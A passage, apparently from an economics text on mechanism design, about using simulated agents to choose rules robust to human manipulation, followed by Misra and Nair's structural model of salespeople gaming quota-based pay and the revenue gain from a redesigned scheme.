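In the last row, the designer believed manipulation was twice as hard as it really was, and ignored how one kind of manipulation can make another easier or harder. The resulting rule was still far better than the ordinary one and avoided the first two disastrous rounds of retraining. Simulated agents may therefore help a designer choose a rule if they capture roughly how hard manipulation is for real people, even if they can't yet forecast how many people will cheat.

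In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair modelled 87 salespeople over three years under a pay scheme with quotas and bonuses. Salespeople may game such a scheme by holding back if a good year leads to a higher quota. The researchers fitted their model to behaviour under the old scheme and used it to find a more profitable one. When the company adopted the new scheme, the salespeople's behaviour changed as predicted, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. They had detailed records of the same people doing the same job, whereas most employers know less about their job applicants.
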